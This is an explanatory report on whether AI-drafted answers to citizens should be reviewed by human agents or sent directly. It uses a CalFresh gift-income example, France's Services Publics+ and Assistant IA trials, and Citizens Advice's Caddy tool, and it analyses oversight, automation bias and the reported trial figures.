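# Human review or automatic sending: AI answers to citizens in public administration

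## What it means for an agent to keep authority over an AI-drafted answer

Public bodies answer citizens' questions about tax, benefits, permits and other services. Many now use AI systems for part of this work, in one of two ways. Under review before sending, the system drafts a reply and a person must approve it before it goes to the citizen. Under direct answering, the reply goes to the citizen without a person seeing it first. An agent is a person who answers the public for a public body or an advice service, although the AI industry also uses the word for software. A suggested answer is a draft that the agent may accept, edit or discard. Escalation means passing a question from the AI system to a person.

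### One question, five arrangements

A benefit adviser in Los Angeles might hear a client mention a cash gift from a family member and need to know whether it counts as income for CalFresh, California's version of the US federal food benefit SNAP (formerly food stamps). *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and gives "it should be counted as income" as the correct reply. Chatbots built on GPT models generally choose that reply, but the same chatbots can also reply that nobody needs to report cash gifts.

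The rules are more complicated than either reply. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 273.9 Income and deductions*, income includes any direct money payment that amounts to a gain. But the regulation excludes irregular income of up to $30 a quarter and treats a non-recurring lump sum as a resource (roughly, savings) rather than income. Under the county welfare department's manual, LA County DPSS's *63-502.14 Unearned Income* (2019), gifts are usually one-off, but they count as unearned income if the household can reasonably expect more of them in the coming certification period (the months for which the office approves the benefit). So a useful reply to a woman whose brother has just given her $400 probably starts by asking her whether he will do it again.

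Her question can travel through five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees the answer first | Who can change it before the citizen has it | What record can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | The agent | The agent | The letter or email; after a phone call, only the agent's note |
| AI draft that the agent edits | The agent | The agent | The draft and the message sent, if the public body stores both |
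| AI draft that a second person approves | The supervisor or the agent, depending on the design | The supervisor, and the agent where the design allows it | The draft, the final text and the approver's name |
| Direct answering with escalation | The citizen; an agent for escalated questions | Nobody; an agent for escalated questions | A transcript, plus the agent's reply to escalated questions |
| Direct answering alone | The citizen | Nobody | A transcript |

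An agent working alone can ask about the brother. With a suggested answer on the screen ("cash gifts count as income, please report it"), the agent can still ask, but first has to notice that the draft omits this question. If the public body keeps only the sent message, nobody can tell later whether the software or the agent introduced a mistake.

A supervisor who approves the draft may know the rules better than the agent but know less about the woman. The supervisor reads the question as the agent typed it, and so misses any detail the agent left out.

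Under direct answering with escalation, a person gets involved only when the system passes the question on or the woman asks for someone. Neither is likely after a confident wrong answer, because the system has not flagged any uncertainty and she has no reason to doubt the reply. Without escalation, she is the only person reviewing the reply, and she asked because she did not know the subject. The public body can still correct the system for the next person who asks. It will also often have a fuller record than a phone call leaves, but that record will not contain anyone's judgement.

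### Answers and decisions

All of this concerns answers, which give information or advice, not decisions, which grant, refuse or change something. The advisers whom Gosciak and colleagues studied work for nonprofit organisations and can only tell the woman what the rules are, while eligibility workers in a government office decide what she gets.

Legal safeguards apply mostly to decisions. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the limits in its draft guidance *What is ADM* (2026). The special rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only where a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human has had a meaningful part in it. Using generative AI to summarise a meeting normally falls outside these rules, and a chatbot that explains the gift rule in general terms presumably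 would too. The boundary is unclear, however, because a companion page, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, defines "decision" broadly to include conclusions that may influence people's actions. A reply telling a named person that she does not qualify, based on the facts she typed in, is a borderline case.

A wrong answer can cost a citizen money even if it isn't a formal decision. Suppose the woman expects a $400 gift every month and is told that gifts do not matter. If she then leaves the gifts off her report, her benefit will be too high. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 273.18 Claims against households* (2011), an overpaid benefit is an amount owed and a federal debt. Connecticut's benefits department, DSS, classifies overpayments caused by its own errors separately from those caused by a household's innocent mistakes, and its staff approve claims for both. The opposite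 error can also cost her money. If she is told that a single gift counts, she may report income she does not have, or never apply.

In *Automating Federal Agencies*, the law professors Blank and Osofsky describe cases where the online assistant of the IRS, the US tax agency, approved deductions that taxpayers could not take, and others where it rejected deductions they could take. A taxpayer who wrongly claims a deduction may owe the tax and a penalty, while one who wrongly forgoes a deduction owes nothing more and probably won't complain. Osofsky said at an event, according to the UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, that simplified official explanations sometimes lead people to give up deductions the law allows them. Errors about deadlines are even harder to repair. If a reply names the wrong month for the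 next income report, the household may learn of the mistake only when the payments stop.

### Where a draft comes from

Government chatbots predate today's AI. Zelenak, in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, sorts the earlier American ones into two types. The IRS assistant is a decision tree in which the user picks from menus, and each choice leads to another question until the user reaches a definite answer that someone wrote in advance. The student-aid assistant Aidan accepts a question in the user's own words but returns a short general explanation and a link, and does not assess the user's own situation.

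Unlike either of these, a language model can write a new answer to a freely worded question. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the likely next piece of text, then train it further to give helpful replies. This process does not guarantee that answers are checked against the benefit rules. The model can produce a false statement in the same tone as a true one, and a small change in the wording of the question can change the reply.

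Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this risk by first searching documents that the public body has approved, such as the county manual, for the passages closest to the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. This gives the agent something to check, especially if the draft quotes the rule word for word, which is why Gosciak and colleagues suggest it. Errors can still occur, because the search can find the wrong passage or an outdated one. The draft can also cite the right source but leave out part of the rule. For example, the county's entry on gifts has two short paragraphs, and a draft that condenses them into one line can leave out the condition about future gifts, which is in the second.

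People do this too. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title term for official explanations that present the law as clear and simple without mentioning its complexity. Agencies were writing leaflets like this long before they had chatbots.

### Right drafts, wrong drafts and the agent's own knowledge

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a wrong AI suggestion, while under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Under-reliance wastes time, and it also introduces an error if the agent replaces the correct draft with a wrong answer.

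How much over-reliance or under-reliance on AI suggestions matters depends on baseline accuracy, the share of questions that agents answer correctly without AI help. This share can be lower than expected. Gosciak and colleagues measured 49% among 31 experienced advisers who answered multiple-choice questions about CalFresh. The questions were hard by design, and guessing would score 20 to 25%. Among other advisers who saw AI suggestions, the researchers found both over-reliance and under-reliance.

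Some invented numbers show why a reviewer does not automatically improve the result. Let an agent repair 40% of the wrong drafts, and spoil 5% of the right ones by putting a mistake in their place. Write *a* for the share of drafts that are right. The share of correct answers after review is then

0.95*a* + 0.40(1 − *a*).

If 600 of 1,000 drafts are right, the agent repairs 160 and spoils 30, and 730 citizens get a correct answer, a large gain over sending the drafts unread. If 900 are right, the same agent with the same habits repairs 40 and spoils 45. That leaves 895, slightly worse than no review at all. The break-even point is a draft accuracy of about 89%. Better software therefore weakens the case for review unless the reviewers also get better at telling good drafts from bad ones. (The sum treats all errors alike, which is unfair to review if agents mainly catch the dangerous ones.)

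### Formal and effective authority

An agent has formal authority over a draft if the software allows edits and no rule forbids them. To have effective authority, the agent also needs time to check the draft, enough knowledge to recognise an error, and some incentive to act on it.

Policies have tended to require only the formal kind of authority. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". In those seven, roughly, the person must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh other relevant information instead of relying on the output. The paper questions whether people can do this reliably. It also warns that a ban on solely automated decisions invites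 rubber-stamping, where someone approves everything so that the process no longer counts as automated. Much of its evidence concerns forecasts and risk scores, though. A drafted answer is easier to check, because an agent can look up the gift rule but not whether a defendant will miss a court date.

Newer rules tend to require that human reviewers have effective authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the EU's AI Act as requiring that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, not merely be present. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the British draft would require a person reviewing decisions to act while the outcome can still change, have the power to change it, have enough training to understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant facts. Most answers fall outside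 both sets of rules, but the requirements suit them well enough.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four conditions for oversight from earlier research: the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (which fatigue alone can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. These conditions are hard to meet in the everyday work of a benefits office. An edit box gives agents the means to intervene, but an agent who covers a dozen benefit programmes may not know that the rules differ for one-off and repeated gifts, and so may see no reason to check the draft. Correcting a draft may also take ten minutes with the manual while other people wait, whereas accepting it takes one click. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance over critical reading. Counting replies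 per hour, for example, in effect limits how many drafts agents will question.

Bad design can then leave people with responsibility for harm but, as Gaube and colleagues put it, not the agency to prevent it. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from 17 interviews on AI in British public services. Participants spoke of a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for oversight and those with the authority or capability to act. One participant also described a success, in which a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary's content was completely different. Had she not read it, the person concerned might have missed out on the right care plan. The story is second-hand and concerns a summary, not an answer to a citizen, but the value of an agent's authority over a drafted answer likewise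 depends on the agent reading it.

### What to ask of every case

Four questions make such different systems comparable. The first is how accurate the citizen's final answer is. Accuracy should be measured on the text after any editing and compared with the agents' baseline rather than with perfection. Blank and Osofsky found that US agencies tended to judge their automated tools by user satisfaction surveys, which don't measure accuracy because people can be satisfied with a pleasant but wrong answer.

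An agent may catch an error before the answer goes out. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time checking from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs together and changes the system. Direct answering removes the real-time check. It can keep systemic oversight, which helps later citizens but comes too late for the woman with the gift. If neither happens, she finds the error herself, perhaps when she gets a letter asking for money back.

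When someone finds an error, responsibility could fall on the agent who clicked "accept", the supervisor, the team that maintains the documents, the supplier, or the public body as a whole. Blank told Gizmodo that agencies need "a clear chain of command" showing who creates and maintains their chatbots. He and Osofsky had met government lawyers who were unsure how their own agency's system arrived at its guidance.

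The number of people who get an answer matters as well as the accuracy of the answers. According to Blank and Osofsky, US federal agencies already handle tens of millions of inquiries a year with automated tools, and it is hard to see how staff could read each reply first. Zelenak's essay opens with a 1990 episode of the sitcom *Roseanne* in which a couple with a question on tax-filing day get a busy signal from the helpline, then queue at the local office, where an employee gives them an answer. An accuracy rate for that office would leave out everyone who hung up or went home, so it should be reported with a count of those people.

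## France: AI drafts that agents edit before sending

Since October 2023, French agents have used AI drafts to answer comments on the website of Services Publics+, a government programme that invites anyone to describe an experience with a public service, such as the pension fund or the gendarmerie. Stanislas Guerini, then the minister for the civil service, launched the trial on 5 October with about 1,000 volunteer agents. Two central directorates ran it: DITP, which works on reforming public services, and DINUM, which leads the state's digital strategy. According to the Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques' *Stanislas GUERINI expérimente l'intelligence artificielle générative dans les services publics* (2023), agents would supervise and modify each reply before sending it.

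### From comment to reply

Suppose a pensioner complains that her file has not moved for two months. She can type or dictate her comment, and the software then proposes a reply. The ministry promised to anonymise all the data, so the model presumably works from the comment alone, without access to her file. An agent reads the suggested reply, can change, add to or delete it, and then validates and sends the text. The pensioner is told that an AI helped to write it. DITP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service des usagers et des agents* (2025) sets out the steps from the agent's review onward and describes agents as remaining in control of the content.

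The rule has loosened, at least on paper. In 2023 the plan was for agents to modify the drafts, but by 2025 they could choose whether to. An agent who sends a draft unchanged may still have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. But a draft written without the pensioner's file can offer little more than an apology and general information. Only the agent can find out why the file is stuck, provided the pensioner has left enough details to identify it.

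Unlike a question about a rule, such as whether a cash gift counts as income, a comment about an experience often has no single correct reply to look up. The trial therefore tests speed and tone more than knowledge of the law.

Since December 2024, four services, including the pension fund and the gendarmerie, have also used AI to summarise the comments in bulk and suggest improvements. Managers can learn from the summaries that files get stuck, but not whether the drafted replies were good.

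### Seven days or nineteen

The government released its first results on 12 December 2023, two months into the trial, in DINUM's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023). AI had helped with half of the replies in the services that volunteered. DITP published a second set of figures in February 2025.

| | December 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | From 7 days to 3 | From 19 days to 3 |
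| Agents | 70% positive about using the tool | 75% consider it a useful aid |
| Users | 74% satisfied with the reply | 68% find replies useful with AI, 57% without |

Three state inspectorates (IGF for finance, IGAS for social affairs and IGA for administration) also cite the figure of 19 days in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), their study of AI across the French public sector for the prime minister's office. They attribute the figure to DITP, so it is not a second measurement.

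Both sets of results end at 3 days, but the first starts at 7 days and the second at 19. The response time therefore falls by a little over half in the first and to about a sixth in the second. DITP's release does not explain why the starting points differ. Perhaps the two averages cover different services. The first average comes from volunteers, who may have been quick already, and the second may include slower services that joined later. A minority of slow services would be enough to explain the gap. If three quarters of comments go to services that take 7 days and a quarter to services that take 55, the average is 19.

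Alternatively, the 19 days could be the time for replies that agents wrote without AI during the same period. DITP compares the usefulness of replies with and without AI in this way. Agents may then have used the tool for easy comments and answered the difficult ones themselves, which would make the AI look faster than it is. But DITP writes that the average response time "was divided by 6", which suggests a before-and-after comparison, so different services or periods seem the more likely explanation. A backlog could also have contributed, since a few comments that had waited for months would raise the earlier average a lot.

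The 3 days reported for 2023 cannot be an average over all replies if the half that agents wrote without AI still took 7 days, because the AI-assisted half would then have averaged minus 1 day. Either the 3 days covers only AI-assisted replies, or the unassisted ones became faster as well. The second is quite possible, because agents may have had more time for those replies, or volunteers in a minister's trial may have answered their comments promptly.

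### What the figures leave out

Before the launch, the Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques promised in its *Plan Téléphone, mesure de la satisfaction des usagers, intelligence artificielle* (2023) that the trial would measure the effect on both response times and the quality of replies. The published results cover response times, but their only evidence on quality is users' opinions.

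DITP could have settled most of the doubts about speed by randomly choosing which comments came with a draft and comparing the two groups. Neither set of results includes such a comparison. Both also lack an error rate and the share of drafts that agents sent unedited. If the system stores each draft with the message sent, a program could easily calculate that share by comparing the two texts. Without an error rate, nobody can tell how many wrong drafts the agents corrected or how many good ones they made worse.

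The 11-point gap in usefulness is probably the most informative number because it comes from comparing two groups. But the comments in the two groups may differ, and people may judge a reply more useful just because it came sooner.

Cunéo and colleagues found the same weakness across the French administration, where AI mostly produces scattered time savings that public bodies do not measure directly. An academic assessment, Huron's *Careful use of AI in French public administrations* (2025), is less favourable than DITP's. It names Services Publics+ and its comment page among experiments that lacked the positive effects seen elsewhere. Huron gives as a success a finance ministry project that automated three of the four stages in handling parliamentary amendments, without any loss of quality. His abstract gives no data for the contrast, so it doesn't refute DITP's figures. He and DITP may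 be judging success differently, since DITP counts days and satisfied users, while the amendments project removed whole stages of work.

### Albert and the France services counters

The trial was also meant to extend to France services, a network of local counters where advisers help people with paperwork from several public bodies. This would have tested AI advice more directly, because people at a counter often ask about a rule, and the adviser can ask them for missing facts before passing on the suggested answer.

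The planned rollout date changed repeatedly. In July 2023 the ministry promised that volunteer advisers would get the tool that autumn, and in October it promised to extend it to the counters by the end of the year. By December, DINUM planned to give them its own AI tool, Albert, "in the coming months". Albert would show its sources.

The name Albert later passed from a tool that helped advisers to a technical layer that they never see. DINUM's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) lists "Albert MFS" (the initials presumably stand for *maisons France services*) among eight AI products that its incubator helped to develop. In discussing the most notable of the eight, the report gives usage figures for three others, including a tool that transcribed 5,500 hours of teaching videos. In June 2025 the government told a member of parliament that Albert was a software interface with which administrations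 could build their own translation, summarising or chatbot services (Assemblée nationale, *Développement de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique*). DINUM's *Albert API*, a web page from 2026, lists it under shared infrastructure, apart from the tools for agents. How the original tool performed at the counters remains unclear.

### The AI Assistant and the work of checking

Agents have instead received a general chatbot, the AI Assistant, for drafting, summarising and similar office work. DINUM tested it with 10,000 licences from December 2025. The government opened it to about a million state agents on 16 June 2026, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026).

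DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) evaluates the test through questionnaires in the finance and justice ministries, 19 interviews and three focus groups. It does not report how often testers checked the Assistant's output or how often they found mistakes. In the final questionnaire, possible errors were the most commonly named risk, cited by 76% of respondents, and distrust of the answers was among the main obstacles to using the tool.

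With outside researchers, DITP also drew up a list of 13 "debts", burdens that are hidden when the tool first saves time and appear later. One is a "supervision debt", the extra work of checking, correcting and approving what the AI writes. Two thirds of respondents thought the Assistant saved them time, but one manager said that in general it did not, "because I have to validate everything". A related debt is the gradual loss of understanding and judgement when people hand their reasoning to the AI. That would make supervision worse as well as more laborious.

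The focus groups included a small timed test with two tasks. In the one most like answering a citizen, participants replied to a chain of emails that contained a request. They took about 21 minutes without the Assistant and 19 with it. Two independent markers gave the replies an average of 14.1 out of 20 without AI and 15.1 with it. Only about 30 volunteers took part, and DITP warns against generalising from them. The testers as a whole were also unusual, as 86% of the sample came from the highest of the three civil service grades.

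Still, the result makes the Services Publics+ figures harder to explain. If a draft saves a couple of minutes per message, faster writing alone can hardly turn 19 days into 3. Most of those days must have been waiting time. A draft may reduce that wait by making an agent less inclined to put the task off, or by letting a slightly understaffed team catch up with its queue. A deadline or a few more staff might have achieved the same.

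### The case for leaving agents in charge

DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État*, published in June 2026, gives the fullest statement of the official case for the agent's role. It has no regulatory force but applies in ministries without their own charter. The guide warns that AI can cite laws that do not exist or miss recent rule changes, and asks for more rigorous checking the more sensitive the work is. Three other arguments for the agent's role would hold even if the drafts were good.

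The first is responsibility. Whoever sends a text answers for it, even if an AI wrote all of it, and a mistake can have consequences under civil service rules. This means the citizen has a person who is accountable for the reply, and that person has a reason to read it before sending. The guide therefore says agents should use AI to prepare a draft, then reread it critically, make the necessary changes and send it themselves. They should never set up an AI to email the public without supervision, and they should not give it a task they could not do themselves. If they have no way to check the result afterwards, they may have to do without AI.

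This last rule is the most demanding part of the guide, because it lets agents rely on a draft only when they are competent to answer the question themselves. A new recruit, for instance, would not be allowed to rely on the Assistant for a pension question she hasn't yet been taught to answer. In the French system, the same agent also checks and signs the answer, whereas at Citizens Advice in England a supervisor approves each AI answer.

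In a written question of May 2025, the left-wing deputy Emmanuel Maurel mentioned Services Publics+ and asked how the state would protect the data that such tools handle (Assemblée nationale, *Risques de l'utilisation de l'IA dans les décisions administratives*). He also worried whether people could trace and understand decisions made with AI, and linked this to the constitutional principle that the law must be intelligible. The government replied that its projects follow principles of human control, traceability and transparency.

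Under the guide, an agent who uses AI in an important decision, such as refusing an application, should keep a record of what the AI proposed, what the agent chose and why. The guide sets no such requirement for ordinary answers, such as the reply to the pensioner. Yet the notice it recommends for letters and other external documents states that an agent has verified the content. The objection that review is a weak safeguard depends largely on how much agents verify, and comparing drafts with sent messages would give some indication of that.

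The second argument concerns individual circumstances. In his preface to the guide, David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, writes that AI must not standardise the service citizens receive. He says the strength of public service lies in judgement, listening, responsibility and human relationships, "qualities that no machine could replace". Citizens often don't know which of their circumstances matter under general rules. The pensioner, asking only about the delay, might mention in passing that her husband died in the spring. An attentive agent would realise that she may have a claim to part of his pension. A language model could in principle make the same connection, so Amiel overstates the point when he says "no machine could replace" these qualities. But an agent can telephone her to learn what she left out, while the model can only use what she types.

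The third argument concerns human contact, which officials present AI as supporting. DITP expects drafts to free agents for conversations with people who need more help. That depends on how managers use the time saved. The directorate's list of debts includes an "intensification debt", in which time savings lead to higher expectations and a denser workload. If that happens, the pensioner's agent will spend the saved time handling more comments instead of telephoning people.

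### Warm replies and answered phones

A Chinese experiment bears on how much of this human quality readers can detect in a written reply. Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, took 20 real exchanges from a national website where people write to local leaders and get written replies. The exchanges covered requests, policy questions, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the official replies to make them clearer, more polite and more empathetic. Each of 220 citizens then rated six replies to other people's messages, three original and three rewritten. They rated the rewritten replies higher for clarity, politeness and empathy, were more satisfied with them, and were more inclined to trust the government after reading them.

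So a reply's warmth is poor evidence that a person took care over it. This weakens the argument from human contact when contact means tone, but not when it means asking a question or making a call. The study also fits the agent's role better than it may appear, because officials wrote the originals and the AI changed only the wording. Services Publics+ does roughly the reverse, with the AI writing first.

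The participants could not judge whether a reply was correct. If better wording alone makes people more satisfied, it may also explain some of the French gap in usefulness. The instructions to GPT-4o also called for reassurance where appropriate, for example by outlining the steps under way or setting clear expectations. In real correspondence, an agent would need to check these reassurances with particular care, because they can commit the office to something it will not do. The sample was young, urban and well educated, with 73% of the citizens aged 35 or under, so people who struggle with official letters might react differently.

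In a second part, 214 civil servants rated messages from citizens, some of which GPT-4o had made calmer and more polite. They found the rewritten messages clearer, more respectful and easier to answer. Zhang and Nie had expected the softer wording to hide how urgent a problem was, but found no consistent effect of that kind.

In Plaisir, a town west of Paris, the share of missed calls fell to 8% after the town hall introduced a chatbot for simple matters such as opening hours and civil status documents. Cunéo and colleagues give the earlier share as 55% in their summary and 65% in the body of the report. The French text of the summary, by IGF, IGAS, IGA (2026), also has 55%, so the translator of the summary did not introduce the discrepancy. On either figure, more than half of all calls had gone unanswered. The percentages don't show whether callers got correct information, but a wrong answer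 about opening hours does little harm, and an unanswered call is worse than most AI drafts.

The national government is now extending direct AI answers to health, where mistakes matter more. Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a public health assistant on Ameli, the state health insurance website, on the day the government opened the Assistant to agents. He promised that it would be available by the end of 2026 and would give people reliable initial guidance and direct them to the right care. The guide for agents allows such chatbots as long as users know they are dealing with a machine. Its model greeting includes a promise that an agent will get back to anyone with a complex request.

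## Citizens Advice in England: a supervisor approves each AI answer

Under the French guide, the agent who sends a reply should also check it. Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice in England and Wales, has divided this work between two people. Its AI tool, Caddy, drafts an answer to an adviser's question, and in the original design a supervisor must approve the draft before the adviser sees it. The charity's group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, built the prototype in about four weeks, then developed the tool with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a unit of the UK government.

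Advisers at Citizens Advice, some of them volunteers, do work that resembles that of a public contact centre, although the organisation is not a public body and they cannot award a benefit or cancel a tax bill. People come to them about benefits, debt, housing, employment and consumer rights (Barrett and Beaumont, *AI in advice and advocacy*), so many of the questions concern government rules. Citizens Advice advised 2.8 million people in 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, an account of a March 2025 webinar. The organisation also has one official role, as the statutory consumer watchdog for energy and post.

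### From the client's question to the approved answer

Suppose a woman who gets Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, rings because her boyfriend is about to move in. The trainee adviser who answers isn't sure how this affects the woman's claim. Before Caddy, the trainee would have searched the guidance with the client on hold, or messaged a supervisor and waited.

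Now the trainee types the question into Caddy, which runs inside the office's chat software. Caddy uses retrieval-augmented generation. In the pilot it drew on two trusted sources, the government's website GOV.UK and the charity's own reference library, AdviserNet. Its drafts linked to the material it had found. The language model was Anthropic's Claude, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy*, in which Stuart Pearson, the head of innovation at the Greater Manchester group, answers questions.

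The draft goes to a supervisor, who approves or rejects it and can add comments. *Introducing Caddy*, the tool's user documentation, states that advisers see only approved responses. If the supervisor rejects a draft, the adviser gets the supervisor's comments instead. Here the draft might be correct but incomplete, stating that the couple will have to make a joint claim. The supervisor approves it and adds that the trainee should ask about the boyfriend's savings, which will count too and could end the claim. The trainee then explains this to the woman in ordinary words.

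A wrong draft that the supervisor rejects therefore cannot mislead the trainee. But a trainee has little reason to question an answer that the supervisor has approved, so the two readers are not independent checks.

For immigration questions, approval also has a legal function. Pearson told SCVO that Caddy fits the accreditation rules for immigration advice because it does not advise anyone directly. A supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates each response.

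The woman may never learn that an AI was involved. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said callers would not know, according to *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a Sky News report republished by Newsio. The charity's transparency principle covers its advisers, who know when they are using AI-generated information. Services Publics+ in France also tells the user that AI was involved.

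### A trial with few published details

*Caddy*, a summary by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, calls the test of the tool a randomised controlled trial. Stanford Law School describes a four-to-six-week pilot in six local offices with the same main results, so both are presumably describing the same test.

Supervisors judged 80% of Caddy's responses good enough to pass on without revision, and approved answers came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The results come from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, which reports a blog post by i.AI's Andreas Varotsis.

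Those calls are only the Caddy side of the comparison. The department's summary does not give the number of advisers in either group or state whether the tool was assigned at random to advisers, offices or calls. The method of assignment matters because advisers in one office share supervisors. If Caddy frees some of a supervisor's time, the control group's questions also get answered sooner, and the trial understates the benefit. If supervisors deal with Caddy's drafts first, the control group waits longer than usual, and the trial overstates the benefit. If the trial randomised whole offices, six are too few to even out the differences between them.

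Advisers also reported their own confidence and whether they could resolve issues, and they knew whether they had the tool. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the answers are right. "Twice as likely" could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. Later summaries make the findings sound firmer. The department describes advisers as "more likely to resolve client issues" without mentioning that this was self-reported. *Building better frontline services*, an i.AI web page, states that Caddy "doubled the confidence" of advisers, which is different from doubling the number who say they are confident.

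Sources also disagree about the time saved. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from 10 minutes to 4, which it calls a 50% drop, though it is 60%. Newsio reports that the average phone call fell from 8 minutes to 4. Newsio's version is hard to believe, because an answer from Caddy took about four minutes to arrive, which would leave no time for the rest of the conversation. The figures probably refer to the wait for an answer. Kyle nevertheless compared them with the 100,000 conversations that HMRC, the tax authority, has every day, and asked people to imagine halving those. If looking things up takes a quarter of a call, for example, halving that part shortens the call by only an eighth.

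### What the 80% measures

Supervisors approved 8 out of 10 of Caddy's drafts unchanged. Stanford Law School reports this as Caddy having "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times", but supervisors can approve a wrong answer, especially if it reads well and the queue is long. They can also revise a correct one, as happened with the draft about the boyfriend's savings, which contained nothing false.

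Two offices with the same 80% approval rate can have very different error rates among the answers they approve, as two invented cases show. In one office, 880 of 1,000 drafts are right. Strict supervisors approve 792 of those and only 8 of the 120 wrong ones, so 1% of the approved answers are wrong. In the other office, 700 of 1,000 drafts are right. More trusting supervisors approve 665 of those and 135 of the 300 wrong ones, so 17% of the approved answers are wrong.

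To tell these offices apart, experts would have to mark a sample of approved answers without knowing that a supervisor had approved them. The same experts could mark answers that supervisors wrote without Caddy, to give a baseline accuracy. The trial's published results include neither measure, nor any test of how many wrong drafts supervisors catch. Gosciak and colleagues examined that question for advisers in an experiment in Los Angeles. The 80% figure also depends on which questions advisers chose to put to Caddy.

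It is still a useful number for planning, because it gives a rough idea of how much correcting supervisors have to do.

### The cost of a second reader

Supervisors were scarce before Caddy. Stanford Law School describes trainees with more complex cases and too few experienced supervisors to guide them, which left clients waiting. *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026), a report from AdviceUK, a membership body for advice organisations, describes similar trouble at other advice services, where demand is rising while experienced advisers leave for better-paid work. Caddy was supposed to relieve supervisors, but in the pilot they became a bottleneck again, and some advisers asked to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases.

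How much time would that save? The trial did not publish supervisors' working time, so the following sum for 1,000 questions rests on assumptions:

- A supervisor spends 2 minutes on a draft that passes unrevised and 6 minutes on one that needs correcting. Writing an answer from scratch also takes 6 minutes.
- As in the trial, 800 drafts pass and 200 need correcting.
- 300 questions are high-risk, and these are harder. Of their drafts 200 pass, against 600 of the other 700.

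| Arrangement | Drafts a supervisor reads | Supervisor minutes | Drafts in need of correction that reach the adviser unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor answers everything, no AI | 0 | 6,000 | None |
| Full review | 1,000 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Review of high-risk questions only | 300 | 1,000 | 100 |
| High-risk questions plus a random 5% of the rest | 335 | 1,090 | 95 |

The editing times have some basis in evidence. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports on more than 500 letters drafted by a different AI tool. Over 45% were ready to send, and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of edits. But those letters only restate advice that an adviser has already given. A supervisor who doubts one of Caddy's drafts may have to look up the law, so 6 minutes seems a fairer estimate.

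On these numbers, restricting review to high-risk questions frees 30 hours of supervisor time and lets through 100 drafts that a supervisor would have changed. Reviewing the other questions therefore takes 18 minutes per correction, or 36 minutes per error if only half of the corrections concern real errors. That time would be very well spent if the typical error is a missed deadline for appealing against an eviction, but not if it is an outdated phone number. Advisers would catch some of the 100 themselves, but trainees would probably catch fewer than supervisors.

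The table also suggests that Caddy, though meant to relieve supervisors, could add to their work. Reviewing all 1,000 answers takes 2,800 minutes, the time a supervisor needs to write about 467 answers from scratch. Caddy therefore saves supervisors time only if advisers used to bring them more than about 467 of every 1,000 questions. If advisers used to look up more of the answers themselves, it adds work, because every question now passes through a supervisor.

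Waiting times can grow much faster than the workload. If a single supervisor needs 2.8 minutes per draft on average and questions arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from draft to decision as 2.8/(1 − *u*) minutes, where *u* is the share of the supervisor's time spent on drafts. The average is 5.6 minutes when the supervisor is busy half the time, 14 minutes at 80% and 28 minutes at 90%. An average of four minutes is possible only if drafts take up no more than about 30% of the supervisor's time. An office that used Caddy more without adding supervisors could therefore lose most of the time it had gained.

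Delay also affects people outside the office, since those who cannot get through in time may ask a general chatbot and get an unchecked answer. In the national poll behind AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 35% of UK adults had used an AI tool for advice or information on problems such as money, benefits or housing. Among people who had sought free, independent advice, 31% had failed to get it, were still waiting, or had waited over a month for at least one issue. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, a consultation response, reports that general chatbots' financial advice lacks nuance and sometimes cites fictional cases.

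### Judging risk before the answer is known

If staff review only some AI answers, a person or a rule must sort the questions before anyone knows whether the drafts are right. The Government Actuary's Department, which advises public bodies on financial risk, applies more human oversight in its own AI work when the decision or output has higher stakes and the judgement is more complex, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Making artificial intelligence work professionally in the Government Actuary’s Department (GAD)*.

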